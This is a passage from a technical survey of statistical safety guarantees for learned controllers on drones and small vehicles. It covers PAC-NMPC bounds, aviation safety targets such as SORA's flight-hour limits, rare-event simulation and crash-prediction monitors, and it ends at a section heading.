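The same limit applies to any method that makes no assumption about the simulator's accuracy. If a simulator leaves out the cause of a rare failure, its results still match every clean real run, so clean simulated runs cannot rule that failure out. With 200 clean real runs, the bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence stays at 1.5%, even after a billion clean simulated runs.

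## Computing the bound during flight

A certificate computed before take-off averages over all the conditions the vehicle might meet, such as the random goals in Kobilarov's campus flights. Once the vehicle is moving, measurements show its position, its speed and the obstacles around it. A bound computed from these measurements describes the risk to this flight over the next second.

*Probably Approximately Correct Nonlinear Model Predictive Control (PAC-NMPC)* (Polevoy, Kobilarov and Moore, 2023) computes such a bound five times a second. In model predictive control, a form of receding-horizon planning, the controller uses a model of the vehicle to plan a short stretch ahead, executes the beginning of the plan, and then plans again from wherever the vehicle has ended up. The small drone trained with RSGF-RL used a policy that was complete before take-off, whereas PAC-NMPC creates a new policy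 for every stretch. It builds on PROPS and has 0.2 seconds to minimise Kobilarov's bound over 1.2 seconds of simulated motion. A graphics processor makes this possible by simulating about a thousand runs at once.

### One planning interval

A plan is a list of nominal commands, one set for each step of 0.1 seconds. The car in the first experiments has two commands, acceleration and steering rate, so a plan of 12 steps has 24 numbers. The policy distribution is a Gaussian with a separate mean and variance for each number. In every planning interval, the program works through these steps:

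1. Measure the vehicle's current state.
2. Draw 1,024 lists of nominal commands from the policy distribution.
3. For each list, compute the path the vehicle would take without noise, and the feedback gains for following that path.
4. Simulate each run again with random noise and with the feedback switched on. Record the cost and whether the run broke a constraint.
5. Find the policy distribution and the α that minimise J⁺ + γ · C⁺, where J⁺ is the bound on the expected cost, C⁺ is the bound on the violation probability and γ is a weight, set to 10 in these experiments.
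6. Go back to step 2 until the time is up, then send the mean of the final distribution to the vehicle.

The feedback in steps 3 and 4 has the form

u = u_nominal + K · (x_nominal − x)

where x is the vehicle's state and K is a table of gains that sets how strongly each command reacts to each deviation from the nominal path. A standard method, the time-varying linear quadratic regulator, supplies K. It approximates the dynamics near the path by linear equations, then works backwards from the end of the plan to find the gains that best balance deviation against control effort.

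The search could choose the gains itself, but a plan for an aircraft with 17 state variables and four commands would then have more than 1,000 parameters instead of 48. Polevoy and colleagues rule this out because it would take too much computation. The extra parameters would also loosen the bound.

Successive plans overlap, so each search starts from the previous result. The program drops the 0.2 seconds that have passed, simulates the old policy from the newly measured state to get a suitable mean, and fills the new steps at the end with zero commands. It also keeps those steps' variances above a minimum, because the search cannot explore if its distribution starts too narrow. The first 0.2 seconds of each new plan cannot change, because the vehicle executes those commands while the program computes.

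### The simulated car

Polevoy and colleagues compared minimising the bound with minimising the sample average plus a penalty for moving away from earlier policies, a comparison that one of Kobilarov's reviewers had asked for in 2015. They used a planning problem in which a simulated car had two seconds to get past two obstacles. Minimising the bound led to a lower estimated cost and a lower estimated collision probability. It also did better than RA-MPPI, an established planner that penalises the worst sampled runs. This suggests that minimising the bound can make a robot safer, but the evidence comes from only one short manoeuvre in simulation.

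The car then drove laps of a path lined with circular obstacles. In each 0.2-second interval, the program completed an average of 54 batches, or about 55,000 simulated runs, and the bound used the latest five. The certified collision probability was consistently 5% or less. To check it, the team simulated further runs in each interval and counted the collisions. They repeated the test after removing the noise from the planner's model, and again after removing both noise and feedback.

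| Planner's simulated runs | Intervals in which the bound held |
|---|---|
| With noise and feedback | 99.8% (all but 1 of 482) |
| With feedback, without noise | 93.9% |
| With neither | 64.7% |

In the case with noise and feedback, the planner and the check used the same noise model, so the 99.8% confirms the calculation but provides no evidence about a real car. In the other two cases, the checking runs included disturbances that the planner's model lacked. Every real vehicle faces some unmodelled disturbances, so these two results are more informative about real vehicles. Feedback limited the effect of the disturbances by steering the car back towards its nominal path.

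### The real car and a small aircraft

The real car was a one-tenth-scale rally car with an on-board computer, and the obstacles were virtual. A motion-capture system supplied the car's position by tracking markers on it with fixed cameras. The team drove the car to collect 2,500 samples of its deviations from the model, then fitted a mixture of three Gaussians to them to represent the noise. The on-board computer needed 20 milliseconds per batch and completed only ten batches in each interval. The bounds were at most 10%, and they held in every interval when checked against simulated runs.

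When the planner included both noise and feedback, the car followed the route and avoided the obstacles. When it included noise but not feedback, the car hit virtual obstacles twice. Polevoy and colleagues suspect that the fitted noise did not capture everything the car does. When the planner left out noise, the car hit obstacles both with and without feedback.

The aircraft was an Edge 540, a model aerobatic plane with a wingspan of 24 inches (61 cm). Its 17 state variables cover position, orientation, velocity, rotation, three control surfaces and the propeller speed. It flew five laps of a square route indoors, close to obstacles. Motion capture again supplied the position, and a desktop computer on the ground did the planning. To plan fast enough for flight, the program linearized the dynamics along one mean path instead of every sampled path, and based the bound on a single batch. It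 completed about 22 batches per interval and certified a collision probability of around 10%. This was a large practical step from Kobilarov's quadrotor, which had existed only in simulation, but the check on the bounds again used the planner's own noise model.

The number of runs explains much of the difference between the three vehicles' bounds, because the bound floor depends on it.

| Vehicle | Runs in the bound | Reported bound | Floor |
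|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | 5 × 1,024 | at most 5% | 3.4% |
| Real car | 2 × 1,024 | at most 10% | 5.4% |
| Aircraft | 1 × 1,024 | around 10% | 7.6% |

The aircraft's bound is about five percentage points higher than the simulated car's, but the floor accounts for four of those points, so the figures are not evidence that the aircraft is twice as likely to collide. A bound of 10% also allows little learning. Even if none of the 1,024 runs collided, the last update could have moved each of the 40 adjustable commands by only about 0.12 standard deviations.

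### Departures from the theorem

The program does not compute the weighted cost exactly as Kobilarov's proof requires. For old runs with costs Jⱼ and weights wⱼ, the ordinary estimate and the one used here are, before damping,

ordinary: (1/N) · Σ wⱼJⱼ

self-normalised: Σ wⱼJⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Self-normalised weights keep the estimate between the lowest and highest observed costs, even far from the old runs, where the ordinary estimate drops towards zero. But they also make the estimate biased. With a single old run, the weight cancels and the estimate is that run's cost, so on average it equals the old policy's expected cost. In the earlier two-gain drone example, this would give a collision rate of 12.5% instead of the correct 8%. With 1,024 runs the bias is usually small, but the proof needs independent terms, and self-normalising makes every term depend on all the runs.

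The vehicle also flies a different policy from the one the bound covers. The bound applies to a vehicle that draws its nominal commands at random from the final distribution, but the controller executes the mean. The mean is usually better because it avoids the random variation in sampled commands, but it can be much worse. Suppose an obstacle stands straight ahead of a car, and the car hits it only if the steering command is within 0.1 standard deviations of zero. If the distribution is centred on zero, about 8% of the sampled policies collide, so a 10% bound on the collision probability would hold even though the mean policy always collides.

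Two smaller gaps remain. The simulated runs use steps of 0.1 seconds, but the car receives interpolated commands 50 times a second. Polevoy and colleagues assume the bounds still hold. They also use the same runs to choose the distribution and α and then to certify them, which is the selection problem described earlier.

Reserving the program's last batch for a test would close all of these gaps except the interpolation. The program would fix the mean policy, simulate it 1,024 times and apply the Clopper–Pearson bound. If there were no collisions, the bound would be 0.3% instead of 7.6%. The test would use one of the 54 batches, which takes about four milliseconds on the simulated car's hardware. The team simulated extra runs to check its bounds, but did not base the certificate on them.

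### Why short bounds do not add up to a safe flight

Suppose a drone flies for one minute, follows each plan of 1.2 seconds to its end, and gets a bound of 10% each time. The minute contains 50 plans. If the chance of a violation is at most 10% in each, whatever happened before, the chance of completing all 50 without one is at least

0.9⁵⁰ = 0.5%

So 50 certificates that each look acceptable guarantee almost nothing about the minute as a whole.

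Confidence also falls, because each bound has a 5% chance of being false and the chance that all 50 are true may be as low as 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%. To have 95% confidence in all 50 together, the team would have to set δ to about 0.1% for each plan. With 1,024 runs, this raises the floor from 7.6% to 11.6%, so no plan could get a bound as low as 10%.

Replanning makes the guarantee weaker still. The vehicle abandons each plan after 0.2 seconds, so it uses 300 plans per minute. The bound limits the chance of a violation during a plan's full 1.2 seconds, but it doesn't limit when the violation happens. In the worst case, the entire 10% chance falls within the 0.2 seconds that the vehicle flies. The guaranteed chance of surviving the minute is then 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion. In reality, replanning makes flight safer because the controller can correct for a gust before it carries the vehicle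 into an obstacle, but the theorem doesn't account for this.

These figures don't mean that the vehicles crash that often. The simulated car's 482 intervals add up to 96 seconds. If its real collision probability were 5% in every 1.2 seconds, it would have had less than a 2% chance of getting through those 96 seconds without a collision.

The test on the last batch would help here too. If δ were 0.1% and none of the 1,024 test runs failed, the bound on each plan's probability of failure would be 0.67%. A vehicle that flew fifty such plans, each to its end, would have at least a 71% chance of surviving the minute, with 95% confidence that all fifty bounds hold. But the guarantee would still apply only to the simulated vehicle.

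Another approach is to plan for the whole flight from the start. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Ma and Chen, 2025) compares the vehicle's actual path with a nominal path that starts at the same point and receives the same commands, but has no noise. The planner keeps the nominal path at least r from every obstacle. If the actual path stays within r of the nominal one at every step of the flight with probability 1 − β, the vehicle is safe for the whole flight with at least that probability. Replanning does not weaken this guarantee, because the planner never resets the nominal path to the measured position.

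The distance depends on how the vehicle responds to small deviations. If they neither grow nor shrink by themselves, the formula for a flight of T steps reduces to

r = σ · √( T · ( ε₁n + ε₂ · ln(1/β) ) )

where σ is the size of the noise in each step and n is the number of state variables. The user can trade ε₁ against ε₂, and one reasonable choice is 2.05 and 2.47. For n = 2, lowering β from 10% to 0.01% then makes r only about two thirds larger. With Kobilarov's bound, the same reduction would take a million times as many runs.

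In return, the method requires known limits on the noise and on how fast deviations can grow. If deviations can grow by 5% in every 0.1-second step, the required distance r grows by a factor of trillions over a minute, far more than any airspace allows. If the dynamics shrink deviations, r grows very slowly with the length of the flight, and Liu and colleagues suggest adding a feedback controller to make them shrink. For an agile aircraft, proving a limit on the growth of deviations may be much harder than simulating a thousand runs.

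### Several vehicles at once

*Multi-Agent Feedback Motion Planning using Probably Approximately Correct Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Gonzales, Polevoy and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to teams of vehicles. At the start of every planning interval, each vehicle sends the others its current state and the mean and variances of its plan. Each vehicle then simulates its own runs together with runs of the others, drawn from the plans it has received. Collisions between vehicles count as violations, as do collisions with obstacles.

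In simulation, three cars had to cross a field of ten obstacles in a wedge formation. Each version of the planner ran on 50 random fields. In some tests, the positions the cars shared contained random errors of around 0.9 metres.

| Planner | Shared positions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| PAC-NMPC | exact | 0 |
| RA-MPPI | exact | 38 |
| PAC-NMPC, errors left out of the simulated runs | with errors | 26 |
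| PAC-NMPC, errors included | with errors | 2 |
| RA-MPPI, errors included | with errors | 33 |

When the planner left out the errors, cars swerved to avoid vehicles that were not there and hit obstacles instead. The cost bound failed in about 10% of plans, compared with 2% when the simulated runs included the errors. For the two following cars, the planner that included the errors reported a higher average violation probability, 18.5% instead of 14.8%, although it had far fewer collisions. This is probably because its simulated runs contained a risk that the other planner left out, so a lower reported risk can come from a worse model.

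Each car's bound assumes that the others will follow the plans they sent. But the cars all replan at the same time, so those plans are already out of date. This resembles the earlier problem of pedestrians who react to a car. Two cars heading for each other could both swerve to the same side, and neither bound would account for this. Gonzales and colleagues reduce this risk with a rule that makes the cars give way consistently, but they do not correct the bound for it. In a test where three cars had to cross the centre of a circle, they blocked each other in 20% of the trials without the rule and in none with it.

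Two simulated fixed-wing aircraft also flew the same rectangular route in opposite directions and kept the required distance from each other for two laps. The team did not test the multi-vehicle version on hardware.

### Looking beyond the horizon

A horizon of about one second also causes practical problems. If a U-shaped wall stands between the vehicle and its goal, the planner steers into the U, because every route around the wall first takes the vehicle further from the goal. *Robust Perception-Based Navigation using PAC-NMPC with a Learned Value Function* therefore adds a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The network takes a lidar scan, which measures the distance to obstacles in all directions, and estimates the cost of the rest of the journey. PAC-NMPC adds this estimate to the cost of each simulated run.

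The network may be wrong, so the program switches off a random 10% of its neurons in each simulated run. *Monte Carlo dropout*, as this is called, produces a spread of estimates that represents the network's uncertainty. The bound on expected cost failed in 65% of planning intervals without dropout and in none with it. However, the runs used to check the bound also included dropout, so the result shows only that the bound holds under this model of the network's errors.

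Polevoy and colleagues (2026) tested the combined method in 100 cluttered simulated environments. It reached the goal in 97 and got stuck in three, with no constraint violations. With a simple distance to the goal in place of the network's estimate, the car got stuck in 24. The learned policy that came with the network, used alone, violated the constraints in seven. In tests on a real rally car with randomly placed barrels, the combined method reached the goal in 19 of 20 arrangements and never hit a barrel, while the learned policy alone collided in three.

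Unlike bounds for single plans, these trials cover whole journeys. With no violation in 100 simulated trials, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the probability of a violation is 3.0% per journey through a new environment of the same kind. For the 20 trials with the real car, it is 13.9%.

### Flying with a depth camera

The 2026 paper also describes an aircraft with a 32-inch (81 cm) wingspan that avoids obstacles using an onboard depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in each pixel. Unlike the car's lidar, the camera covers only part of the surroundings, 87 degrees horizontally and 58 degrees vertically, and it turns with the aircraft.

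Polevoy and colleagues trained three networks in simulation. One is a policy that proposes commands, and another estimates the remaining cost of the journey. The third takes the current depth image and a planned change of position, and predicts the image the camera would record from there. The first two networks need these predicted images to evaluate places the aircraft has not reached. Projecting the current image to the new position with simple geometry was not accurate enough, as only 13% of the pixels came within a factor of 1.25 of the correct depth. The network achieved 92% on simulated images.

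The program makes a new plan every 0.1 seconds, covering the next 1.1 seconds. Each search starts from the commands that the learned policy would give along its own predicted path. If that path breaks a constraint, the search starts from the previous plan instead. Two conditions that were only part of a weighted sum, or of a single combined bound, in earlier versions are now separate hard limits:

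- The bound on the violation probability must be at most 10%.
- The upper bound on the expected remaining cost at the end of the plan must be no higher than the estimated remaining cost now.

With 1,024 simulated runs the floor is 7.6%, so a plan can meet the first limit only if at most about 24 of its runs break a constraint, even if the policy distribution does not change.

In the last round of the search, the program reduces the variances to a small fixed value, so the sampled policies are close to the mean. The aircraft still flies the mean policy, but that policy now differs less from the certified ones. Kobilarov's bound benefits from this only if the final runs are sampled from the narrowed distribution. If the bound for the narrowed distribution had to be computed from runs sampled from the wide one, the penalty for narrowing 44 parameters at once would be enormous.

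A hard limit cannot ensure that a safe plan exists. An aircraft cannot stop in a dead end, and the optimisation fails if none of the sampled runs satisfies the constraints. Polevoy and colleagues prove that if training penalises violations heavily enough and a sufficiently safe policy exists, some commands close to the optimal ones are safe and also reduce the remaining cost. But the proof applies to the exact optimal policy and its exact costs, which trained networks only approximate.

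In simulation, the aircraft had to cross 100 random rooms, each with up to six semicircles of pillars that act as traps. A run succeeded if the aircraft reached the goal without violating an obstacle constraint.

| Method | Success in 100 rooms | With a horizontal bar added |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 81% | 46% |
| PAC-NMPC with a map and a path planner | 85% | 76% |
| PAC-NMPC with the three networks | 90% | 76% |

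The path planner penalizes routes that cross space the camera has not yet observed. The gap between 90% and 85% could easily be chance. The version with networks had a clearer advantage in average cost, which was much lower, and it flew without a map. Both additions were necessary. The success rate was 3% without the learned starting point and 11% with geometric projection instead of the prediction network. The horizontal bar, which had not appeared in training, hurt the learned policy's performance far more than that of either version of PAC-NMPC.

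The team then flew the aircraft in ten random arrangements of obstacles built from play tunnels, in a hall that also contained steel beams and a spiral staircase. The aircraft sensed obstacles with its own camera, but it relied on a laptop, connected over WiFi, for planning and on motion capture for its position and velocity. The version with networks succeeded in eight of the ten environments, while the learned policy and the version with a map each succeeded in four. If two methods were equally good, a lead of at least eight to four would occur about 8% of the time, so these flights suggest an improvement but do not establish it.

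### What the 10% covers

The prediction network has limited influence on the collision bound because its images affect only where the search starts and how it scores the end of each run. The collision constraint uses only images that the camera has recorded, going back about one second, and requires a distance of at least 0.6 metres from every obstacle in them. A bad prediction can therefore lead the aircraft towards a dead end, but it cannot remove a recorded obstacle from the collision count.

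The count leaves out obstacles that the camera has not recorded. A simulated run that passes behind a pillar counts as safe regardless of what is there. The 10% therefore limits the chance of breaking a constraint during the next 1.1 seconds, considering only obstacles that appear in the last second of images. Polevoy and colleagues write that the bounds depend on the current observations and "do not guarantee global safety" over a whole flight. To include hidden obstacles, the program would have to place them at random in the simulated runs, and the bound would depend on whether real buildings resemble those random placements.

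Errors in the images also directly affect the bound. In one flight, noise in the camera's data looked like an obstacle, and the certified violation probability jumped. Missing a real obstacle is more dangerous because the bound stays low despite the risk. The program reduces each image to 16 by 12 pixels, so at a distance of five metres one pixel is nearly half a metre wide. This resolution is enough for pillars 40 to 80 centimetres thick, but a cable could disappear from the image.

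The limit on the remaining cost depends far more on the networks. It bounds the average output of one network given images predicted by another. If both are wrong in the same places, the bound can hold while the aircraft makes no progress. Polevoy and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the network's estimate and the true remaining cost is unknown. They also say the dropout still needs to be calibrated so that the spread it produces matches the networks' real errors.

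The ten real flights did include hidden obstacles, camera noise and the aircraft's true aerodynamics. Two of them failed, which gives a 95% confidence Clopper–Pearson upper bound of 51% on the failure rate in new environments of this kind.

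## How many runs an aviation safety target would take

Aviation authorities set safety targets per flight hour, whereas the certificates described so far cover a run or a single plan. PAC-NMPC's 10% limit on the chance of breaking a constraint, for example, covers a 1.1-second plan. An aircraft that just met this limit, with a constant rate of violations, would break a constraint about 345 times an hour. The most lenient European flight-test target for drones allows one loss of control in ten hours, so the certified rate would have to fall by a factor of several thousand to match it. The two figures count different events, since an aircraft can break a constraint by passing within 0.6 metres of a pillar without crashing. The real aircraft must also have done far better than its limit, because it completed eight flights out of ten.

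### Targets for drones

European operators who want to fly a drone beyond the limits for everyday flights usually have to carry out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) publishes the method, most recently in *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The target for deaths on the ground is fewer than one per million flight hours. The target for mid-air collisions is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours where pilots mainly look out for each other, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart. EASA chose these values so that drones would pose no greater risk to bystanders than manned aircraft do.

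Nobody can test a drone by counting deaths, so SORA turns the target into a limit on how often the operation goes out of control. Each operation gets a specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL) from I to VI, which rises with the size and speed of the drone, the number of people below and the traffic around it. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) sets the maximum rate at level s to 10⁻ˢ losses of control per flight hour, or one in 1,000 hours at SAIL III. In a comment on an EASA proposal, S. Pizziol explained that about 1,000 losses of control at SAIL III lead to one death, which gives one death per million flight hours, in line with the target.

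At the lower levels, EASA accepts statistical evidence from flights. Flying 30 hours for SAIL I, 300 for SAIL II or 3,000 for SAIL III without a failure counts as proof with 95% confidence. These hours come from the rule of three. Ten drones flying around the clock would complete the 3,000 hours in twelve and a half days. EASA does not consider the method feasible from SAIL IV upwards. The UK CAA is more permissive. Its *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methodology* lists 30,000 hours for SAIL IV and rules the method out only above SAIL V.

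Several of EASA's conditions match those for a valid certificate. The designer has to freeze the drone's configuration before the first flight, and the flights have to represent the intended operation. EASA also expects the designer to allow for pilots with limited experience. But the designer does not have to show that the failures follow a binomial distribution, which the rule of three assumes.

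A drone that loses control once in 10,000 hours on average is ten times better than SAIL III requires, but it has only a 74% chance of completing 3,000 hours without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would have to lose control only about once in 58,000 hours. A designer who planned from the start to allow one failure would need about 4,740 hours of testing to get the same confidence as from 3,000 hours without a failure.

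Under EASA's approach, the designer instead finds the cause of a failure, changes the design and does additional tests, and the campaign then usually resumes where it stopped. Suppose a drone loses control after 2,000 hours, and the modified version flies another 1,000 without losing control. Those 1,000 hours alone bound the new version's rate of losing control at about three per 1,000 hours, three times the limit. The earlier 2,000 count only if the change removed the cause and did no harm elsewhere. Kobilarov uses likelihood ratios to treat an old version's runs as evidence about a new one, while EASA relies on engineering judgement and extra tests.

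### Rules for learned components

Flight hours may not be enough if the drone's controller is a neural network. The UK CAA warns that some systems, including software, can't be analysed accurately through hours of operation, and it asks for other methods, such as model checking. A test can measure how fast a motor wears out, but software can work perfectly for 3,000 hours and then fail every time it receives a certain input.

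In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls the necessary types of evidence "not predetermined" and plans to gain experience project by project, with small drones among the first. The FAA considers existing software guidance inadequate for neural networks because engineers cannot trace thousands of weights back to written requirements. One remedy it suggests is extensive stress testing of the learned component, followed by tests of the whole system and the aircraft.

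The FAA also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Every new version of a learned system needs its own safety assurance, and the FAA treats learning systems as a research topic. PAC-NMPC makes a new plan every tenth of a second, but it would probably count as learned because its networks and search procedure stay fixed. A drone that used reward-weighted regression to update its gains in service would be a learning system.

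EASA is still developing its rules for AI in aviation. A project by EASA and Daedalean, a company working on neural networks for aircraft, had studied performance guarantees for these networks by 2020. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the agency opened a three-month consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation in November 2025. In a separate draft of its technical guidance, EASA added reinforcement learning to the methods covered. The 3,000-hour rule, however, applies to the whole drone and was not written for learned controllers.

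### From flight hours to runs

If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour and each run lasts T hours, the chance of failure in one run is

p = 1 − exp(−λT) ≈ λT

With no failures, the exact binomial bound at 95% confidence needs about 3/p runs. Kobilarov's bound needs about 6/p² even for an unchanged policy, because its slack shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs. For runs of six minutes, or a tenth of an hour, the numbers are:

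| Target per flight hour | Failure rate per run | Flight hours, exact bound | Runs, exact bound | Runs, Kobilarov's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ (SAIL I) | 1 in 100 | 30 | 300 | 60,000 |
| 10⁻² (SAIL II) | 1 in 1,000 | 300 | 3,000 | 6 million |
| 10⁻³ (SAIL III) | 1 in 10,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 600 million |
| 10⁻⁴ (SAIL IV) | 1 in 100,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 | 60 billion |
| 10⁻⁵ (SAIL V) | 1 in a million | 300,000 | 3 million | 6 trillion |
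| 10⁻⁷ (mid-air collision) | 1 in 100 million | 30 million | 300 million | 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 10⁻⁹ (mid-air collision, controlled airspace) | 1 in 10 billion | 3 billion | 30 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ |

With the exact bound, the length of a run does not affect the total flight time. If the runs last 12 seconds instead of six minutes, SAIL III takes 900,000 runs, which still add up to 3,000 hours. With Kobilarov's bound, shorter runs increase the total, because p² falls faster than T. For SAIL III, 12-second runs raise it from 60 million hours to 1.8 billion.

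A failure rate of "1 in 1,000 runs" is hard to interpret without knowing how long each run lasts. For 12-second runs, it means one failure in every 3.3 hours of flight, which does not meet even the SAIL I target. If failures cluster around take-off and landing, a rate measured on short mid-flight runs can't be used to estimate the failure rate for a whole flight.

The targets apply to all causes together, so motors, batteries, radio links and pilots contribute to the permitted rate of losses of control along with the control policy. If the policy may account for only a tenth of that rate at SAIL III, showing that it meets this limit by testing the policy alone takes 30,000 hours.

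### The limits of testing

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that no practical test can establish the reliability that airliners need. To demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, a single aircraft would have to fly for 342,000 years without a failure, and a hundred aircraft for 3,420 years each.

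They also considered two ways around this. The first is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers remove bugs, and to extrapolate from that trend. But this requires a model of how bugs appear, and nobody can check the model at failure rates too low to observe. The second is to run several independently written programs together. If each fails once in 100,000 hours and they fail independently, two programs rarely fail at the same time. But people who solve the same hard problem can make the same mistake, and showing that they don't would again take an impossibly long test.

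Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, using Bayesian reasoning. Suppose an engineer starts out considering all failure rates equally plausible, and the system then runs for t hours without a failure. The probability that it survives another s hours is

t / (t + s)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is only 50%. For the risk of failure in the next hour to be one in a billion, the system has to have run for about a billion hours without failure. An engineer who starts with strong confidence in the system needs fewer hours, but that confidence has to come from a source other than the test. Littlewood and Strigini examined such sources, including the quality of the development process, and found none strong enough for targets of this kind.

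The argument applies to extreme targets, not to SAIL III, which a small team can reach in weeks. Large fleets can meet stricter targets than that. According to DroneXL's *DCRO* (2025), the manufacturer DJI reported 5.4 million flight hours for two of its products. That many hours without a loss of control would put an upper bound of about one in 1.8 million hours on the rate. But fleet records come from many software versions, and owners choose where and when to fly. EASA gives SORA applicants no automatic credit for data from everyday drone flights.

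Simulators can produce far more hours. The graphics processor that planned for PAC-NMPC's simulated car completed about 55,000 runs of 1.2 seconds each every 0.2 seconds, or 330,000 hours of simulated driving per hour. At that speed, simulating three billion hours of one fixed policy would take about a year. That makes the number of runs feasible, but the certificate is only useful if the simulator's failure rate matches the real one to within about one failure per billion hours.

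### Using the low variance of rare failures

Much of the difference between 3 million runs and 6 trillion comes from the step in Kobilarov's proof that assumes the largest possible second moment. For a fixed policy and a cost of 0 or 1, the true second moment is p itself, and using it gives

p ≤ m + √( 2p · ln(1/δ) / n )

where m is the observed failure rate. With no failures, certifying one in a million then takes 6 million runs.

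The improvement persists when some runs fail. Ten collisions in 10 million runs give an upper bound of 388 per million with Hoeffding's inequality, 2.1 per million with the formula above and 1.7 per million with the exact binomial method.

This requires no new assumption for a fixed policy, but if the policy has changed, the engineer also has to guarantee a cap on the weights of the old runs. With a cap of 3, certifying a failure probability of one in a million takes 18 million old runs. However, no inequality of this kind can give a bound below 3/n for n runs, so variance-aware bounds cannot overcome Butler and Finelli's objection.

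### Steering runs towards failure

*Rare-event simulation* makes failures common in the simulator and then corrects the estimated failure rate to account for the change. One version reweights runs, as Kobilarov's method does, but it changes the distribution of the disturbances rather than that of the policy's gains.

Suppose a drone collides only if a gust from the left is more than 4.75 standard deviations above average. With Gaussian gusts, that happens about once in a million runs. The engineer moves the centre of the simulated gusts to a = 4.75, and about half of the runs now end in a collision. A run with gust strength z gets the weight

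w = exp( a²/2 − a · z )

which is the ratio between the gust's real probability and its probability in the simulation. The average of w over all runs, counting zero for those without a collision, estimates the true rate. After 1,000 runs, the typical error is about 7% of the rate. Ordinary simulation would need about 185 million runs for the same accuracy.

The method can also produce a certificate. In a collision z is at least 4.75, so no colliding run can have a weight above 0.000013. With this as the maximum value for each run, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 0.5 per million after 1,000 runs. If the estimate is one per million, the drone's collision rate is certified to be at most 1.5 per million, far below the 3/n floor.

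Using fewer runs relies on knowledge about the gusts and about which of them are dangerous. If the gusts are 10% stronger than in the simulator, the true collision rate is nearly eight per million. If equally strong gusts from the right also cause collisions, the true rate is two per million, but the steered runs almost never include such a gust. The estimate stays at one per million, with an apparent error of 7%.

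Finding the right direction is harder in a realistic simulator, which draws a new gust at every time step. The weight of a run is then a product of hundreds of ratios. Kobilarov avoided this difficulty by drawing the gains once per run.

A second technique, *multilevel splitting*, leaves the gusts unchanged and divides a rare failure into stages that are each more likely. The first stage might be coming within five metres of an obstacle. Many copies of the simulation are then restarted from the moments when the drone got that close, to see which come within three metres, and so on until a collision. If there are six stages and a tenth of the runs pass each one, the collision rate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, the typical error is roughly 23%, about the same as with 18 million ordinary runs.

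Splitting works well only when near misses lead up to the failures. Copying the runs closest to obstacles does not help find a software fault that stops the motors in open air, because no near miss leads up to it.

### Handing failures to a backup

The third reply divides the target between a policy and a monitor that predicts the policy's failures. If the policy fails in one run in 1,000, and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of those failures, unpredicted failures occur once in a million runs. The target therefore seems to require only two modest rates instead of one extreme rate.

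Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022), in *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, built such a monitor for the Parrot Swing, the small drone from the PAC-Bayes experiments. The drone's policy uses a depth image to choose a manoeuvre. A second neural network receives 20 depth images a second and uses the latest four to predict whether the drone will crash. If it predicts a crash, the drone stops and lands. Because stopping takes about half a second, the warning has to come at least ten images before the collision.

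The team runs the policy in simulated environments and records which runs fail, so it does not need to know how the policy works. A prediction is wrong if the network gives no warning before a crash, or gives one on a run that would have succeeded. Each run counts as one sample, so the many similar images within a run do not violate the independence assumption. The team used 10,000 environments to train a prior over predictors, and another 10,000 to choose the final distribution by minimising a PAC-Bayes bound on the share of wrong predictions.

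This share can be a poor target when failures are rare. Farid and colleagues give an example in which 12.5% of runs fail and, even after the most alarming observation, the probability of failure is only 50%. The predictor with the fewest wrong predictions then never warns, so it misses every failure. For a policy that fails once in 1,000 runs, a monitor that never warns would be right 99.9% of the time.

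They therefore also place separate bounds on the share of failures that the predictor misses and the share of successful runs that it interrupts. A weight sets how much each matters in training. Bounding the two separately widens the margin. For missed failures, the margin is at least the ordinary PAC-Bayes margin divided by the share of runs that fail. With 10,000 environments and 95% confidence, the ordinary margin is at least 2%. Dividing by a failure rate of 25% gives 8%, but dividing by a rate of one in 1,000 gives more than 2,000%, which is useless. Farid and colleagues point out that the number of examples of the rarer outcome limits the bound.

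They tested the drone among randomly placed obstacles, and in a harder setting with further obstacles hidden behind the first ones.

| | Random obstacles | Hidden obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's failure rate without the predictor, in simulation | 25.3% | 51.4% |
| Certified limit on wrong predictions | 12.8% | 15.4% |
| Wrong predictions in simulation | 10.1% | 12.5% |
| Wrong predictions in real flights | 1 of 15 | 2 of 15 |

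The bounds are fairly tight. With random obstacles, they guarantee that at most 12.8% of flights end in a crash without a warning, which is about half the policy's failure rate.

In the 30 real flights, the predictor caught all 11 failures and gave three false alarms. To check a warning, the team repeated the flight with the predictor switched off. If the two settings are pooled, catching 11 out of 11 failures means the miss rate is at most 24%, with 95% confidence. The flights also left out camera errors, because a computer generated the depth images from positions measured by a motion-capture system.

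The team also tested predictors for a robot arm that picks up mugs. In one of three settings, 4 of 30 real predictions (13.3%) were wrong, slightly above the certified 13.0%, but the difference could easily be chance.

Conformal prediction would need less data, since its error shrinks as 1/N instead of 1/√N. But its guarantee holds on average over all the training sets the team might have collected, while a manufacturer that trains one predictor and installs it in every drone needs to know how that predictor performs. In a simple simulated problem with a permitted error of 5%, the average error was within the limit, but many individual predictors exceeded it.

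### What splitting the burden assumes

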